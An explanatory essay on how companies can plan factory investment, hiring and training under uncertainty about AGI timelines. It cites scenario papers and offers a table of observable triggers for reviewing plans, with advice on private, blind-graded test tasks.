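AGI that does intellectual work would change a manufacturer's design and purchasing departments long before it replaced the assembly line. The manufacturer can pay slightly more for a new factory with spare floor space and a larger power connection, so it can add robots later without rebuilding.

Interest rates may matter more to a manufacturer than robots do. A factory that costs $100 million and earns $8 million a year for 25 years is worth about $139 million at a real rate of 3%, but only $93 million at 7%. If AGI pushes rates up, a factory that looked profitable could turn out to be a mistake even if its products sell as planned. Borrowing at a fixed rate would keep the manufacturer's payments from rising, but other investments could still return more than the factory.

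### An employer planning to hire

Suppose a trainee costs an employer $80,000 more than they produce over the first two years and then produces $40,000 a year more than they cost. The employer breaks even after four years and loses money if AI takes over the work before then.

A company that cannot know whether AGI is near still has reason to hire and train people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, considers modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and hardly affects unemployment. An employer that had stopped training people would then be short of experienced staff, as hospitals would have been if they had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

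A company can keep its options open by hiring temporary contractors. They cost more per hour, but the company can let them go without having paid for years of training. For permanent jobs, it makes sense to hire people who can also deal with customers or judge the quality of AI's work, since those skills will be useful for longer.

### When should the company change its mind?

The consultancy Gartner's guide *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* suggests signs for companies to watch for. For example, a company that considers AGI impossible would check whether the hype dies down and advances slow. Looking for evidence against one's own view is sensible, but two managers could easily disagree about whether hype had died down.

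Sarma and colleagues propose more specific triggers for reassessing long timelines: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, because models can now finish some tasks that take a person about a week. The second looks further off, because Claude "led" only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August.

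They also warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones. A trigger is more useful for starting a review. A company could use triggers like these, with thresholds that suit its own business:

| What the company observes | What it should review |
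|---|---|
| For two quarters running, it can use more than half of AI's work on its own test tasks without changes | Hiring for that kind of work |
| A finished task costs less with AI, including checking and corrections | Prices and outsourcing contracts |
| A customer replaces its product with something the customer built using AI | Any project that takes years to pay back |
| A cheaper model matches its main supplier's on the test tasks | The supplier's contract |
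| AI completes several projects lasting weeks in its own field, without help | Every plan that assumes AGI is far away |
| AI's results on the test tasks do not improve for a year | Every plan that assumes AGI is near |

The last trigger is easy to forget. Without it, a company would react to every impressive new model and never to a long period without progress, so it would drift towards betting on AGI.

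The tests need enough tasks to be reliable. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 50 tasks could easily be from 36% to 64%. With 200 tasks, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. The company should also keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The people who normally check such work should grade the results without knowing which ones came from AI.

Some decisions shouldn't wait for these results. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and workforce changes on the effects they observe. By the same reasoning, a company should strengthen its defences as soon as a model can break into networks like its own, even if no attacker has used one yet. It can usually wait to reorganise a department until AI has done that department's work well for several months.
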